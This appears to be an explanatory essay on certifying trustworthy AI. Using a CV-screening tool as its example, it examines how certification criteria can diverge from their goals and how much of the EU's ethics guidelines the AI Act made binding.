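# Certification Criteria for Trustworthy AI and Whether They Measure What They Are Meant To

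## What does a certificate for an AI system attest?

Certification gives outsiders information about a product, process, person or organisation that they could not easily get for themselves. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) define it as the attestation that one of these meets specified criteria, which are the conditions for passing. The Energy Star label on American appliances and the CE mark on many products sold in the EU are certificates in this sense. Certificates for AI are newer. Malta's government opened a scheme in 2020. Most such schemes aim for some version of "trustworthy AI", meaning systems that are fair, secure, accountable and so on.

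*Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines attestation as issuing a statement that something has fulfilled "specified requirements". A specified requirement is a "need or expectation that is stated". It can be detailed or general, and the definition does not require it to be sensible. The standard adds that the assurance in such a statement is not, by itself, a contractual or legal guarantee.

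### A tool that screens job applications

A software company might sell employers across the EU a tool for screening job applications. When several hundred people apply for a vacancy, the tool compares each CV with the job description and gives it a score. A recruiter opens the applications with the highest scores and may never open the rest. Employers buy the tool, but it matters most to the candidates, who did not choose it and may not know whether software or a recruiter turned them down.

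The American lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* concerns three features of Workday's hiring software. According to the company's description, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), one compares a CV with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and a third surfaces past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built them, using different training data, and each customer decides which to switch on and how to configure them. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. According to *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026), the plaintiff accuses Workday of blocking him from over 100 jobs before any employer considered him, and more than 15,000 people have joined an age-discrimination claim. Workday replies that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", and that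 there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined. The two sides are still arguing over who may sue together.

Configuration complicates certification because an assessor examines the vendor's tool in one set-up, and each employer may use a different one.

Having a human make the final choice is also not much comfort. The European Commission's service desk for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, describes a similar system that ranks candidates for vacancies at an employment agency, where caseworkers may rely heavily on the ranking to get through large volumes of applications. Annex III of the Act lists systems meant to "analyse and filter job applications" among its high-risk uses because, according to Recital 57, they can affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights as workers. The resulting duties, including a conformity assessment (a procedure that checks whether a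 product, process or organisation meets set requirements), apply from 2 December 2027. An amending law postponed them from August 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

### Who takes part

Cihon and colleagues name the roles in certification. The object is the thing to be certified, here the screening tool. The applicant is whoever controls the object and asks for the certificate, here the software company. (Job-seekers are applicants too, so "candidates" is a clearer word for them.) The assessor examines the tool against the criteria, and the certifier issues the certificate based on that examination. One body can do both jobs. The audience is whoever the certificate informs, here employers and perhaps regulators.

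Job candidates can read a hiring tool's certificate, but they cannot choose a different tool except by not applying for the job. The buyers who can reward a good certificate are mostly not the people a bad tool would hurt. An employer also loses when software discards a good candidate, but it will rarely find out.

The software company can also assess itself. Cihon and colleagues call this self-certification, but ISO/IEC use "certification" only for attestation by a third party and call first-party attestation a "declaration". ISO/IEC define a third party as one that is independent of the provider and has no interest in the object as a user. An outside consultant who runs an internal audit for the company and under its control still counts as a first party.

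Self-certification has an obvious conflict of interest, which Cihon and colleagues think audits and liability can sometimes address. It can still do some good. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, rebuilt a program that recognises emotions in faces and assessed it using a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. They first found that the data contained too little information on race and age to judge fairness. They changed the data, improved the model and ended with a more accurate system that met the criteria they had examined. But the same people built, tested and passed the system. They also ran out of time, so they examined only two of the catalogue's six dimensions and left out others that they had also rated as medium risk. They disclosed these limits, but a vendor with a product to sell might be less open.

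Third parties have this problem too. *Zur Glaubwürdigkeit von Zertifizierungssystemen* (Jahn, Schramm and Spiller, 2003), a German economic analysis of food labels, points out that the supplier hires the certifier that is supposed to check it. The supplier wants the certificate as easily as possible, so it has a reason to pick a lenient certifier, and the certifier earns more if it spends less on checking. The usual safeguard is accreditation, in which another body attests that the certifier is competent and impartial. Jahn and colleagues regard accreditation as largely a formality that involves no supervision of the actual work, although some food schemes add a separate check on the certifiers. For AI, *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the British government's data ethics centre (CDEI), raises the idea of certifying the assessors themselves,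 both firms and individuals.

### Product, process, person, organisation

A company selling the screening tool could advertise four quite different certificates, and a hurried buyer might assume that any of them is about the tool itself.

| Object | What the certificate would attest | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Product | This version of the tool met the criteria when the assessor examined it | How the tool behaves once an employer has reconfigured it |
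| Process | The company developed the tool by a set procedure | Whether the procedure produced a good tool |
| Person | An engineer on the team passed a course in AI ethics | Whether the engineer used any of it |
| Organisation | The company has policies, responsibilities and reviews in place | Whether any one of its products performs well |

The last row is the most likely to mislead. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and certification bodies already offer certificates for it. Autischer and colleagues stress that it is a management-system standard, not a technical specification for individual systems, so holding the certificate does not automatically mean complying with the AI Act. A certified company could still produce a screening tool that ranks candidates badly.

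Certificates for people and organisations can still be useful. A company with good habits will presumably apply them to the next version of its software, whereas a product certificate becomes more outdated with every update. But certifying people and organisations provides only indirect evidence about the tool.

### Why anyone wants a certificate

Economists sort the qualities of a product by how hard they are for a buyer to discover. Buyers can check some before paying, such as whether a CV-screening tool handles Polish. They discover others by using the product, such as whether it saves recruiters time, and a certificate adds little in either case.

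Cihon and colleagues define credence attributes as qualities that outsiders can identify only as trends, after repeated observations, and give bias as an example. A candidate rejected by a hiring tool sees only one decision, and even an employer with a few dozen vacancies a year may be unable to distinguish bias from chance. A certification scheme could do so by collecting thousands of decisions.

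Potemkin attributes, named after the sham villages of Russian legend, are qualities that no outsider can establish from the finished product. Jahn and colleagues give the examples of organic farming and the humane treatment of animals, which even a laboratory cannot detect in the food. For the screening tool, the equivalents are how thoroughly the company tested it before release and whether anyone with the power to stop the launch read the results. Checking either one requires access inside the company.

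The difference affects how much sellers risk by lying. A seller who lies about a credence attribute runs a real risk that a consumer group, a competitor or the state will examine the product and expose the lie. Lying about a Potemkin attribute carries hardly any such risk, so anyone can make the claim and buyers have no reason to believe it. Jahn and colleagues conclude that the market fails, following the economist George Akerlof's argument about "lemons". In that argument, buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones discount every seller's claims, so a seller who paid for quality cannot earn the money back.

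Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that the AI market is now in this state. They cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small and covers investors rather than personnel departments, but the average employer buying a screening tool is probably no better equipped. Publishing more information does not obviously fix the problem, because a company that documents its tool's weaknesses reveals them to plaintiffs and competitors, a risk it could avoid by staying silent.

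According to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), certificates give sellers easier access to foreign markets, less duplicated compliance work and lower liability risk. The paper also claims that certification lets governments, businesses and the public trust that a system has met agreed thresholds of safety, fairness and accountability.

Read literally, that claim is modest, because it concerns thresholds. The buyer still has to take the certificate on faith. Jahn and colleagues observe that a quality label is itself a Potemkin good, since consumers can hardly judge its criteria or how carefully anyone applied them. An employer who relies on a certificate instead of assessing the tool therefore has to assess the criteria.

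### Inside one criterion

Suppose a scheme requires that, in testing, the tool put women forward at no less than 0.8 times the rate at which it puts men forward. The scheme's designers had to make five decisions to arrive at this criterion, even though it looks like a purely technical test that a tool either passes or fails.

A certification scheme needs a goal, the real-world outcome it is meant to produce. For hiring software, the goal might be that fewer suitable people lose a chance at a job because the software misjudged them. It could instead be a more diverse workforce or cheaper hiring, and no engineering fact decides between these goals. The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the product of two years of discussions among academics, companies and auditors, says the field's first difficulty is settling what certification should achieve and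 who should decide that. It found that early standards for managing AI either left "responsible" undefined or defined it in detail that might not match what governments or societies want. It argues that governments should set the objectives because standards committees are the wrong place for that debate.

Our designers next chose a construct, the abstract property that a measurement is supposed to capture. They picked fairness, specifically equal treatment of women and men. This criterion would not help the people in the Workday collective, whose complaint is about age.

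The indicator is the quantity that the assessor calculates. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and the tool puts forward 240 of the women and 300 of the men. The rates are 24% and 30%, the ratio is 0.8, and the tool passes. Suppose also that 400 people in each group could have done the job well, and that the tool put forward 200 of those women and 280 of those men. Among suitable candidates the rates are 50% and 70%, and the ratio is about 0.71, so the same tool fails on the same applications. The second indicator is much closer to the goal because it takes into account the suitable people whom the tool passed over (200 women and 120 men). But it requires knowing who was suitable, which is very hard to establish for people whom nobody hired, so it is understandable that a scheme would use the first.

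The tool passes with a threshold of 0.8 but would fail with one of 0.85. Testing can establish the tool's score, but somebody has to set the threshold by deciding how much inequality is tolerable.

Last, the designers had to say what evidence counts. They could accept a report from the vendor, have the assessor rerun the test, or demand records from employers who use the tool on real vacancies, and these sources might well disagree. Cihon and colleagues recommend qualified independent assessors who gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents, and who repeat their assessments over time. Even these assessors may not know the candidates' ethnicity or age, because many CVs do not mention them. Autischer and colleagues had a similar problem and adapted another project's software to create the labels their fairness analysis needed, so their result depends partly on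 how good those labels are.

Social scientists describe measuring a concept in a similar way. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), researchers start with a "background concept", the broad and often contested set of meanings of a word like fairness. They narrow it to an explicit definition, build an instrument to measure what the definition describes, and apply the instrument to particular cases. Part of the concept can be lost at each step. Researchers can stop once they have a number, but certifiers also need a threshold to decide whether a system passes.

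The certificate attests that the tool reached a ratio of 0.8 on that indicator and that evidence. Employers and candidates want to know whether the tool will reject good candidates. Papakonstantinou and colleagues distinguish outputs, which are properties of a system in controlled settings, from outcomes, which are its effects on people and institutions over time. The ratio is an output, while the goal is an outcome. Even if the certificate is accurate and there is no symbol-substance decoupling, in which the holder does not meet the criteria in practice, there can still be what Cihon and colleagues call means-ends decoupling, in which the holder meets the criteria without bringing the goal any closer. A certificate cannot show how often this happens or whether better criteria can prevent it.

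## How can a system pass every criterion and still miss the goal?

Suppose two companies sell hiring tools, and both hold certificates for reaching the 0.8 ratio between women and men. The first company tested a version it never sold, and the version employers use would fail. The second company's tool does reach 0.8, but it still turns away many people who could have done the job well. A stricter audit would catch the first company but not the second, because the second company's tool meets the criterion.

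The company that tested the wrong version is an example of symbol-substance decoupling, and the honest company's tool is an example of means-ends decoupling. Cihon and colleagues also use the term symbol-substance decoupling for cases where a certifier refuses a tool that meets the criteria. Both ideas come from research on organisations, where researchers noticed empty compliance long before they noticed useless criteria.

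### Rules that exist on paper

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many of their formal rules and departments because these win trust. An organisation that has the structures people regard as proper finds it easier to raise money, avoid accusations of negligence and survive, whether or not the structures improve its work. Hiring is one of their examples. Candidates, managers and government agencies tend to trust an employer that follows accepted procedures, such as equal-opportunity programmes or personality tests. A certificate for a hiring tool could easily win trust in the same way.

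Accepted procedures often get in the way of the work because they are general and the work is full of special cases. An organisation loses trust if it drops them and efficiency if it follows them exactly. Organisations usually solve this by keeping the procedures on paper and letting staff work much as they did before, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

The gap between meeting criteria and achieving the goal lasts because managers keep inspection to a minimum and information about results tends to disappear. Meyer and Rowan write that hospitals, for example, try to ignore their cure rates. Outsiders cooperate, including accrediting agencies, which accept credentials at face value because that is more stable and certain than inspecting. Meyer and Rowan contrast a car, which customers and governments can inspect, with a high-school graduate, whom legal action cannot so easily discredit.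 Like the graduate, a hiring tool is probably harder to discredit than a car.

None of this has to be fraud. Meyer and Rowan thought people in such organisations often acted in good faith and worked hard to make things run, and they took no position on whether decoupling did harm overall. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), drawing on 359 interviews about 17 multinationals, found that companies sometimes decouple deliberately and sometimes without intending to. Heavier penalties may deter a vendor from cheating, but they will help less when its lawyers have promised something its engineers never heard about.

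Cihon and colleagues recommend repeated assessments by independent assessors and serious consequences for failure, such as a damaged reputation or lost customers. They also recommend keeping assessments from becoming so burdensome that good applicants stay away. The last two recommendations conflict somewhat, because an assessment that takes a good vendor little effort is likely to be easier for a bad vendor to pass.

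### Rules that companies follow to no purpose

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) argues that growing demands for accountability and transparency push organisations to bring their practices into line with their policies, but that a gap remains between means and ends. Bromley and Powell consider this gap more common and more consequential than the one between policy and practice. As organisations try to monitor and evaluate work whose connection to the goal is unclear, their structures grow more complicated, they reform themselves endlessly, and they often divert resources from their core goals. For example, a vendor's engineers might fill in fairness reports when they could be studying wrongly rejected CVs. The paper is a critical review of earlier research, so "more common" is Bromley and Powell's reading of the literature, not a count.

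Cihon and colleagues think means-ends decoupling arises when a scheme's designers look at only part of a problem, misjudge its causes and prescribe the wrong action. They describe three mistakes that can result.

One reason a system can pass every criterion and still miss the goal is that the criteria impose uniform rules on different circumstances. Cihon and colleagues give the example of a requirement to use a certain dataset because it represents demographic groups well. Once somebody publishes a better dataset, the systems tied to the old one fall behind. Circumstances also differ between places. If a scheme tested every hiring tool in the EU on the same few thousand CVs from German office workers, a pass would be little evidence of how the tool treats nurses in Portugal. Cihon and colleagues expect criteria tailored to the circumstances to perform better, but also to cost more to develop.

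Designers can also write rules so narrow that following them moves the harm elsewhere. This is called the "waterbed effect" because pressing down on one part of a waterbed pushes the water up in another. Cihon and colleagues give the example of a performance standard that developers can meet only with more computing power, which uses more energy and harms the environment.

The hiring tool could produce a waterbed effect among the candidates. Suppose 2,000 people apply, half of them women and half of them under 40, and the tool fails the 0.8 test. The vendor notices that the men in this pool have more years of experience on average, so it reduces the weight the tool gives to experience.

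| Group (1,000 candidates in each) | Candidates put forward before the change | Candidates put forward after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 225 | 240 |
| Men | 315 | 300 |
| Under 40 | 255 | 350 |
| 40 or over | 285 | 190 |

The ratio of women's rate to men's rises from 0.71 to 0.8, and the tool passes. But older candidates, who used to do slightly better than younger ones, now go forward at about half the younger candidates' rate. These figures are invented, but any vendor that adjusts a tool to improve one number risks a similar result, and if the scheme measures only that number, the assessor will not notice. Vendors may also adjust a tool purely to pass, which is a separate problem.

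The remaining mistake is to prescribe actions so rigidly that an applicant cannot use a better method. Cihon and colleagues give no AI example of this, but Malta's scheme, which they describe, could produce one. In most cases it requires a "harness", software that controls how the system behaves in specified kinds of failure, and a "forensic node", which logs the system's activity and must be physically kept in Malta. A developer that had found a safer way to handle failures might still have to build the harness. Similarly, a criterion for hiring tools could require a recruiter to read every CV the tool rejects. A vendor might protect candidates better by having recruiters read a random sample slowly, but it would fail that criterion.

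A scheme can avoid all three mistakes and still address what some people consider the wrong problem. Cihon and colleagues note that AI experts disagree about whether to focus on near-term or long-term AI. They treat this as a question of ethics and accept that some schemes will have to take a side.

### Why stricter enforcement can make things worse

In *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, Wijen (2014) argues that the two obvious remedies for both failures, better criteria and stricter enforcement, conflict in "opaque" fields, where it is hard to see what companies do, to connect what they do with results, and to measure the results. Wijen's cases are sustainability labels for products such as coffee, cocoa and fish.

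The argument begins with why companies in opaque fields fail to comply. Their problems have many interacting causes, so they overlook things that matter. Practices vary so much among other companies that they cannot tell which to copy. And since outsiders can hardly observe them, companies that would rather not pay for compliance can pretend to comply.

Designers of labels have a remedy for each of these. Detailed, uniform rules direct a company's attention to the right issues and leave little room for interpretation. Strong incentives, such as higher prices for labelled goods and the threat of losing the label, motivate it to comply. Training in standard "best practices" teaches it how, and monitoring becomes easier when every company does the same thing. Wijen expects a scheme without these features to get little real compliance in an opaque field.

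But the field is still opaque, and the remedies fit it badly. When a problem has many interacting causes, a rule about one may make another worse. A uniform practice will suit only some places if circumstances vary. Requiring companies to follow it also prevents those that best understand their local problem from acting on what they know. Cihon and colleagues later described the same three mistakes for AI. Wijen also argues that designers make these mistakes because they are trying to secure compliance, and that trying harder can take the scheme further from its goal.

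Wijen says that curing empty compliance tends to worsen means-ends decoupling, and vice versa. This trade-off is between the remedies, so a scheme can still have both problems.

The main examples concern Fairtrade and come from a 2012 report by the Forum of African Investigative Reporters. Fairtrade prohibits child labour, but many small farmers told the reporters that enforcing this could reduce a family's income and therefore the children's chances of going to school. Fairtrade also required small farmers to join cooperatives, which, according to the report, worsened their exploitation by traditional cocoa bosses. These cases show that well-meant rules can backfire, but not how often they do, or whether the same farmers' children would have been better off under a looser rule. Wijen's paper is theoretical and leaves the size of the trade-off for others to test.

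The trade-off also weakens as a field becomes more transparent. Wijen's example is athletics, where strict doping tests need not get in the way of fair play. A single AI product can have transparent and opaque parts. It is easy to check whether a hiring tool can read a CV in Polish, so a strict rule about this does little harm. It is much harder to establish whether the tool passes over good candidates, so a strict rule based on a convenient number could easily lead a vendor to pursue the number instead of the goal.

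### Do Wijen's remedies reopen the door?

Wijen does not think a scheme in a highly opaque field can ever fully achieve its goals, but proposes three ways to reduce the trade-off. All three loosen the rules somewhat, so they might allow empty compliance again.

To think systemically, designers should map how the parts of a problem affect one another, and run simulations or write scenarios before settling on a rule. In a very poor region where a total ban on child labour would make families poorer, this might lead them to limit children's hours and tasks and require employers to provide schooling. Cihon and colleagues similarly thought that the criteria in the European Commission's White Paper on AI would need to promote a "systemic mindset".

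This remedy does not encourage empty compliance, since the rules it produces can be as strict as any others. A designer who had tested the 0.8 rule on old applications and broken down the results by age would have seen the waterbed effect and could have added a criterion for age. But a simulation needs a model of what causes what, which Wijen's argument takes as hard to know from the start, so designers will mostly find the side effects they thought to look for.

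A scheme can get companies to internalise its goals by selecting applicants that already share them, training them regularly and having them learn from one another, as some labels do through farmers' clubs. Companies that care about the goal need fewer and less specific rules, and they can be inventive. Cihon and colleagues recommend this approach for AI too, as a remedy for both kinds of decoupling.

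Fewer and vaguer rules suit an insincere company, and an assessor can hardly tell a sincere vendor from one that has learned to sound sincere. Wijen admits it would be naive to expect companies with purely instrumental motives to internalise a standard's goals. A vendor of hiring software earns its money from employers who want to get through applications quickly, so its motives will be mixed at best. Internalised goals seem useful alongside strict criteria, but it seems risky to relax the criteria because of them.

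Wijen proposes a few core principles for everyone, plus "niche" rules adapted to local settings. Small fisheries in poor countries with little data, for instance, need a different standard from the large operations that the Marine Stewardship Council certifies. Starbucks and Conservation International developed a coffee standard through field experiments in the countries concerned, and found practices that a standard imposed from above would have missed. A certification scheme for hiring systems might have one set of criteria for supermarkets that fill thousands of similar jobs and another for hospitals that recruit only a few surgeons a year, too few for a ratio of selection rates to mean much.

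The rules within each niche can stay specific and enforceable, so this remedy gives up less than internalisation does. The difficulty is setting the boundaries between niches, because vendors will want to belong to the one with the easiest criteria, and somebody has to decide when a setting is different enough to need its own. Assessors must also know several rulebooks instead of one.

### What critics and coffee farmers add

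Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, object to using "decoupling" for both empty compliance and means that fail to achieve their ends. They argue that the first concerns how organisations keep the trust of onlookers, while the second is a technical problem of effectiveness. They add that ends are "moving targets", which people often choose to fit the means they already have. This second point does apply to certification. A committee that can measure selection rates may gradually come to define fairness as equal selection rates, and the criterion can then no longer miss its goal because the committee has redefined the goal to match it.

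They also object that Wijen's trade-off is too static. A company that makes a public promise it does not yet keep exposes itself to criticism, and may be "morally entrapped" into keeping it. On this view, empty compliance can be an early stage of real compliance, and a scheme that eliminates it may lose companies that would have improved.

Wijen (2015), in *Coupling, Not Decoupling, Should Be Institutional Theory's Mantra*, agrees that this sometimes happens but doubts that it is ever complete. Rules in opaque fields can be interpreted in so many ways that the people who write them and the people who follow them will rarely agree completely, as Frank Dobbin's history of equal-opportunity employment in the United States illustrates. Their interests also differ. For example, a standard may require a company that only wanted access to a market to take expensive measures against pollution, and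 dialogue does not remove that expense.

Even if Haack and Schoeneborn are right about companies in the long run, they give certifiers little reason to tolerate empty certificates. While the vendor is still working toward what it promised, employers buy the tool believing that someone has checked it, and candidates suffer the consequences. A public pledge could put the same moral pressure on the vendor without misleading anyone about whether the tool has been checked.

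Coffee offers a better test of whether strict rules work, because many certification schemes compete in it. They cover an estimated 40–50% of world production, according to Evidensia's *How effective is private regulation in incentivizing more sustainable production practices*. *Mainstreamed voluntary sustainability standards and their effectiveness* (Dietz, Grabs and Chong, 2019) studied 659 coffee producers in Honduras under the most widely used standards, including Fairtrade and Rainforest Alliance. It matched certified farmers with similar uncertified ones and compared them on eight social and environmental practices. On most of these, farmers did more of what the standard required where its rules were stricter and where they received a higher price for their coffee. Stricter rules helped only if farmers knew them.

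*Selling Sustainability Short?* (Grabs, 2020) reached a similar result with a larger sample of 1,900 farmers in Honduras, Colombia and Costa Rica. Clear, strict rules and substantial price premiums had the strongest positive correlation with likely changes in behaviour. But most coffee standards were moving away from strict rules, and Grabs doubts that looser rules can produce premiums high enough to pay farmers for the more expensive practices.

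These results support the first half of Wijen's argument, that clear rules and strong incentives secure compliance, and they are a reason not to use the second half to excuse vague criteria. They do not refute the second half, because Dietz and colleagues measured what farmers did, and a farmer can follow every rule without becoming less poor or having more birds on the farm. The findings are also correlations, so some of the effect may come from differences in which farmers join strict schemes.

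Dietz and Grabs (2022), in *Additionality and Implementation Gaps in Voluntary Sustainability Standards*, distinguish two gaps in the same Honduran data. An implementation gap means that farmers do not follow the rules. An additionality gap means that the rules require only what farmers would have done anyway. Additionality gaps are easy to miss in AI certification. If most hiring tools already have a ratio above 0.8, a scheme with that threshold can accurately certify all of those tools without changing any candidate's prospects.

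The evidence here on forestry is thinner. According to Wijen, Lars Gulbrandsen's 2010 book on forest and fishery certification found only a modest positive effect. Wijen also describes research on sustainability standards in general as inconclusive, with some studies finding no effect or a negative correlation. Labels had meanwhile become very popular, and certified timber had about half of the British market, so a label can succeed commercially while researchers still disagree about what it achieves.

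### How the types of AI certification compare

Cihon and colleagues rated four types of AI certification on how feasible they are and how well they avoid the two kinds of decoupling. In the table, "coupling" means the absence of decoupling, so a high rating is good.

| Type of certification | Feasibility | Symbol-substance coupling | Means-ends coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems, by the company itself | High | Low | Medium |
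| AI systems, by a third party | Medium | High in their table, medium in their text | Medium |
| Individuals, by a third party | Medium | Low | Low |
| Organisations, by a third party | Medium | High | Medium |

They label the ratings as their own judgments, based on the management literature and a study of seven programmes and proposals. The study drew on public documents and three interviews. Several of the seven had no track record to judge. Malta's scheme had received no applications, an IEEE scheme was still in development, and the Australian government had not acted on a proposal from its chief scientist. The ratings are therefore mostly about designs from 2021.

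Cihon and colleagues give no type of certification a high rating for means-ends coupling. Self-certification does as well as third-party certification because they think that documenting its own practices encourages a company to take responsibility for them. An independent assessor makes a certificate more believable but does not by itself bring the criteria closer to the goal. Certificates for individuals do worst because knowledge of a fast-moving field goes out of date and a course cannot guarantee good conduct afterwards.

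The text and table rate third-party certification of systems differently, which directly affects the hiring tool. The text rates it "medium" because third parties can check a vendor's claims, but assessment and enforcement may fall short in practice. That reasoning seems sound for a new kind of product that few assessors have experience with, so "medium" is probably the safer reading. On that reading, a certificate for the vendor's organisation, though only indirect evidence about the tool, is more likely to be accurate than one for the tool.

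## What do the European guidelines mean by trustworthy AI, and how much of it did the law keep?

Cihon and colleagues rate ways of certifying AI regardless of a scheme's aim. In Europe the stated aim is usually "trustworthy AI", and the fullest account of that idea is the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019 by the High-Level Expert Group on AI. The European Commission had recruited the group's 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. The guidelines are voluntary, but the AI Act reuses much of their vocabulary.

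### More than a property of the software

According to the expert group, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. The group used "robust" in both a technical and a social sense, because even well-meant systems can do harm. It considered each component necessary but not sufficient on its own. A hiring tool that breaks no law could still fall short, for instance by marking candidates down for the layout of their CVs. The guidelines cover only ethics and robustness.

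The guidelines start from four principles based on fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. Explicability means that people can find out what a system is for and, as far as possible, why it reached a decision. Fairness has a substantive side, which includes freedom from unfair bias, and a procedural side, which is the ability to contest a decision and get redress. A hiring tool that made few mistakes would do well on the substantive side, but it would do badly on the procedural side if the people it wronged had nobody to complain to.

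The principles can conflict. The group's example is predictive policing, which may prevent crime but can involve surveillance that restricts people's liberty. The group offered no formula for resolving such conflicts. It said developers should reason from evidence, document the trade-offs they make, and not go ahead with a system in its current form if they can't find an ethically acceptable trade-off.

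The group derived seven requirements from the principles. People should stay in control of an AI system, and the system should be technically sound and safe. Its developers should protect privacy and manage data properly, be open about how the system works, treat different groups fairly, and consider its effects on society and the environment. Finally, someone should be accountable for the system and its results.

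The hardest part of the guidelines to certify is their systemic conception of trustworthiness, which takes in every actor and process around a system throughout its life. The group called for "a holistic and systemic approach" and compared AI with aviation, nuclear power and food safety, where public trust depends on the whole arrangement. For the hiring tool, that arrangement includes the vendor, the manager who chose the employer's cut-off score, the recruiter who opens only the top 20 applications, and whoever answers complaints. Because the recruiter stops at 20, better software can do little for a good candidate ranked 21st.

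That seems to describe accurately how people come to harm. But no single company controls the whole arrangement, it differs between employers, and it is hard to see what the pass mark would be. Assessors can examine parts of it, but this costs more than testing the software.

Some people thought the guidelines were too soft. Thomas Metzinger, one of the few philosophers in the group that wrote them, complained in the *Tagesspiegel* in 2019 that industry had dominated the work and that "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should ban altogether, had disappeared from the text. The AI Act later banned some uses.

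### A questionnaire without a pass mark

In July 2020, after a trial of an earlier version, the group published the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (ALTAI). It turns the seven requirements into questions that a company answers about its own system, many of them starting with "Did you". The company states whether it has a strategy for avoiding unfair bias, whether it considered other definitions of fairness before choosing one, whether it consulted the workers affected, and whether it has a way of evaluating environmental impact. An online version uses the answers to show how well the company thinks it meets each requirement, and gives recommendations.

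Most of these questions are not criteria, because they set no threshold and do not specify what evidence counts. A vendor with a two-page bias strategy that nobody reads and a vendor whose staff rerun the tests every month can both truthfully answer yes. The answers also mainly describe what the company did, and much less what happened to the people its system assessed.

This is a reasonable design for a tool meant to make developers think. The guidelines had warned that trustworthy AI is "not about ticking boxes", and a team that debates its definition of fairness may build a better system. But when an employer is given a completed ALTAI as proof of quality, it mainly shows that someone filled in the form.

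### What became binding

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its Recital 27 lists all seven requirements from the guidelines and explains all of them except accountability. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties. The duties for high-risk systems are mostly in Articles 9 to 15 and 17, and they fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name.

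| Requirement in the guidelines | Closest duty for high-risk systems | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to oversee the system, override it and stop it (Article 14) | Binding |
| Technical robustness and safety | The provider manages risks throughout the system's life (Article 9) and achieves an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Binding, but without numbers |
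| Privacy and data governance | Data for training and testing must be relevant and sufficiently representative (Article 10) | Binding for data quality; privacy remains a matter for data protection law |
| Transparency | The provider supplies technical documentation (Article 11), automatic logs (Article 12) and instructions for users such as employers (Article 13) | Binding towards authorities and employers, narrower towards candidates |
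| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The provider examines its data for harmful bias and takes measures against it (Article 10) | Narrowed mostly to bias; diverse teams and public participation are voluntary (Article 95) |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None in these articles | Voluntary (Article 95) |
| Accountability | The provider runs a quality management system that sets out who is responsible for what (Article 17) | Narrowed mostly to records and internal responsibilities |

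The law kept the least of the guidelines' requirement on societal and environmental well-being, which covered energy use, effects on work and social relationships, and effects on democracy. Article 95 only requires the authorities to encourage voluntary codes of conduct on such matters, and under Recital 165 these codes should have clear objectives and indicators. If hiring software led millions of people to write their CVs for a machine, Articles 9 to 15 would not require the vendor to measure that. The European committee that writes AI standards is drafting one on environmental impact, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official quality portal. But those articles impose no matching duty on vendors.

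The expert group wanted transparency to include explanations suited to the people a system affects, whereas Article 13 of the Act covers what the employer needs to know. Other articles do provide for candidates. Article 26 requires employers to tell them about the use of a high-risk system, and Article 86 gives people whom a decision significantly affects a right to an explanation of the system's role in it.

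The law kept part of the systemic conception. Under Article 26, employers have duties such as following the instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the tool and monitoring how it works. However, the provider's risk management covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information. If recruiters might read only the top 20 applications, the provider may only have to warn them against it. The conformity assessment examines the provider's work and not the employer's use of the tool.

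*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and again changed, in two places, how much of the guidelines the law kept. Companies previously had to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. They now have to take measures to support that knowledge, but do not have to guarantee any particular level.

The same law widened the permission to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. Vendors of high-risk systems may use such data if no other data, including synthetic data, would work, and they must delete it afterwards. Employers may now use it too, although the new Article 4a expressly places no obligation on them to look for bias. This removes a legal obstacle to testing for ethnic bias, but someone still has to ask candidates for their ethnic origin.

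### From a legal duty to a criterion

No assessor can test a tool against an "appropriate level of accuracy". The Act leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The EU has regulated products this way since 1985, putting essential requirements in the law and technical details in standards.

The process starts with a request from the European Commission. The Commission sent its first request for AI in 2023, before the Act was final, and an amended one in 2025. Both went to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. The Commission asked them to cover ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The list omits well-being and has no separate area for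 fairness, although one of the drafts deals with bias.

A joint committee called JTC 21, whose experts join through the national bodies, then writes the drafts. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain that "shall" marks a requirement in a standard, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission, so a committee can reduce a criterion from a requirement to a recommendation by changing one word. Once a draft is ready, anybody can comment on it in a public enquiry, and the national bodies vote. An annex shows which clause corresponds to which legal requirement.

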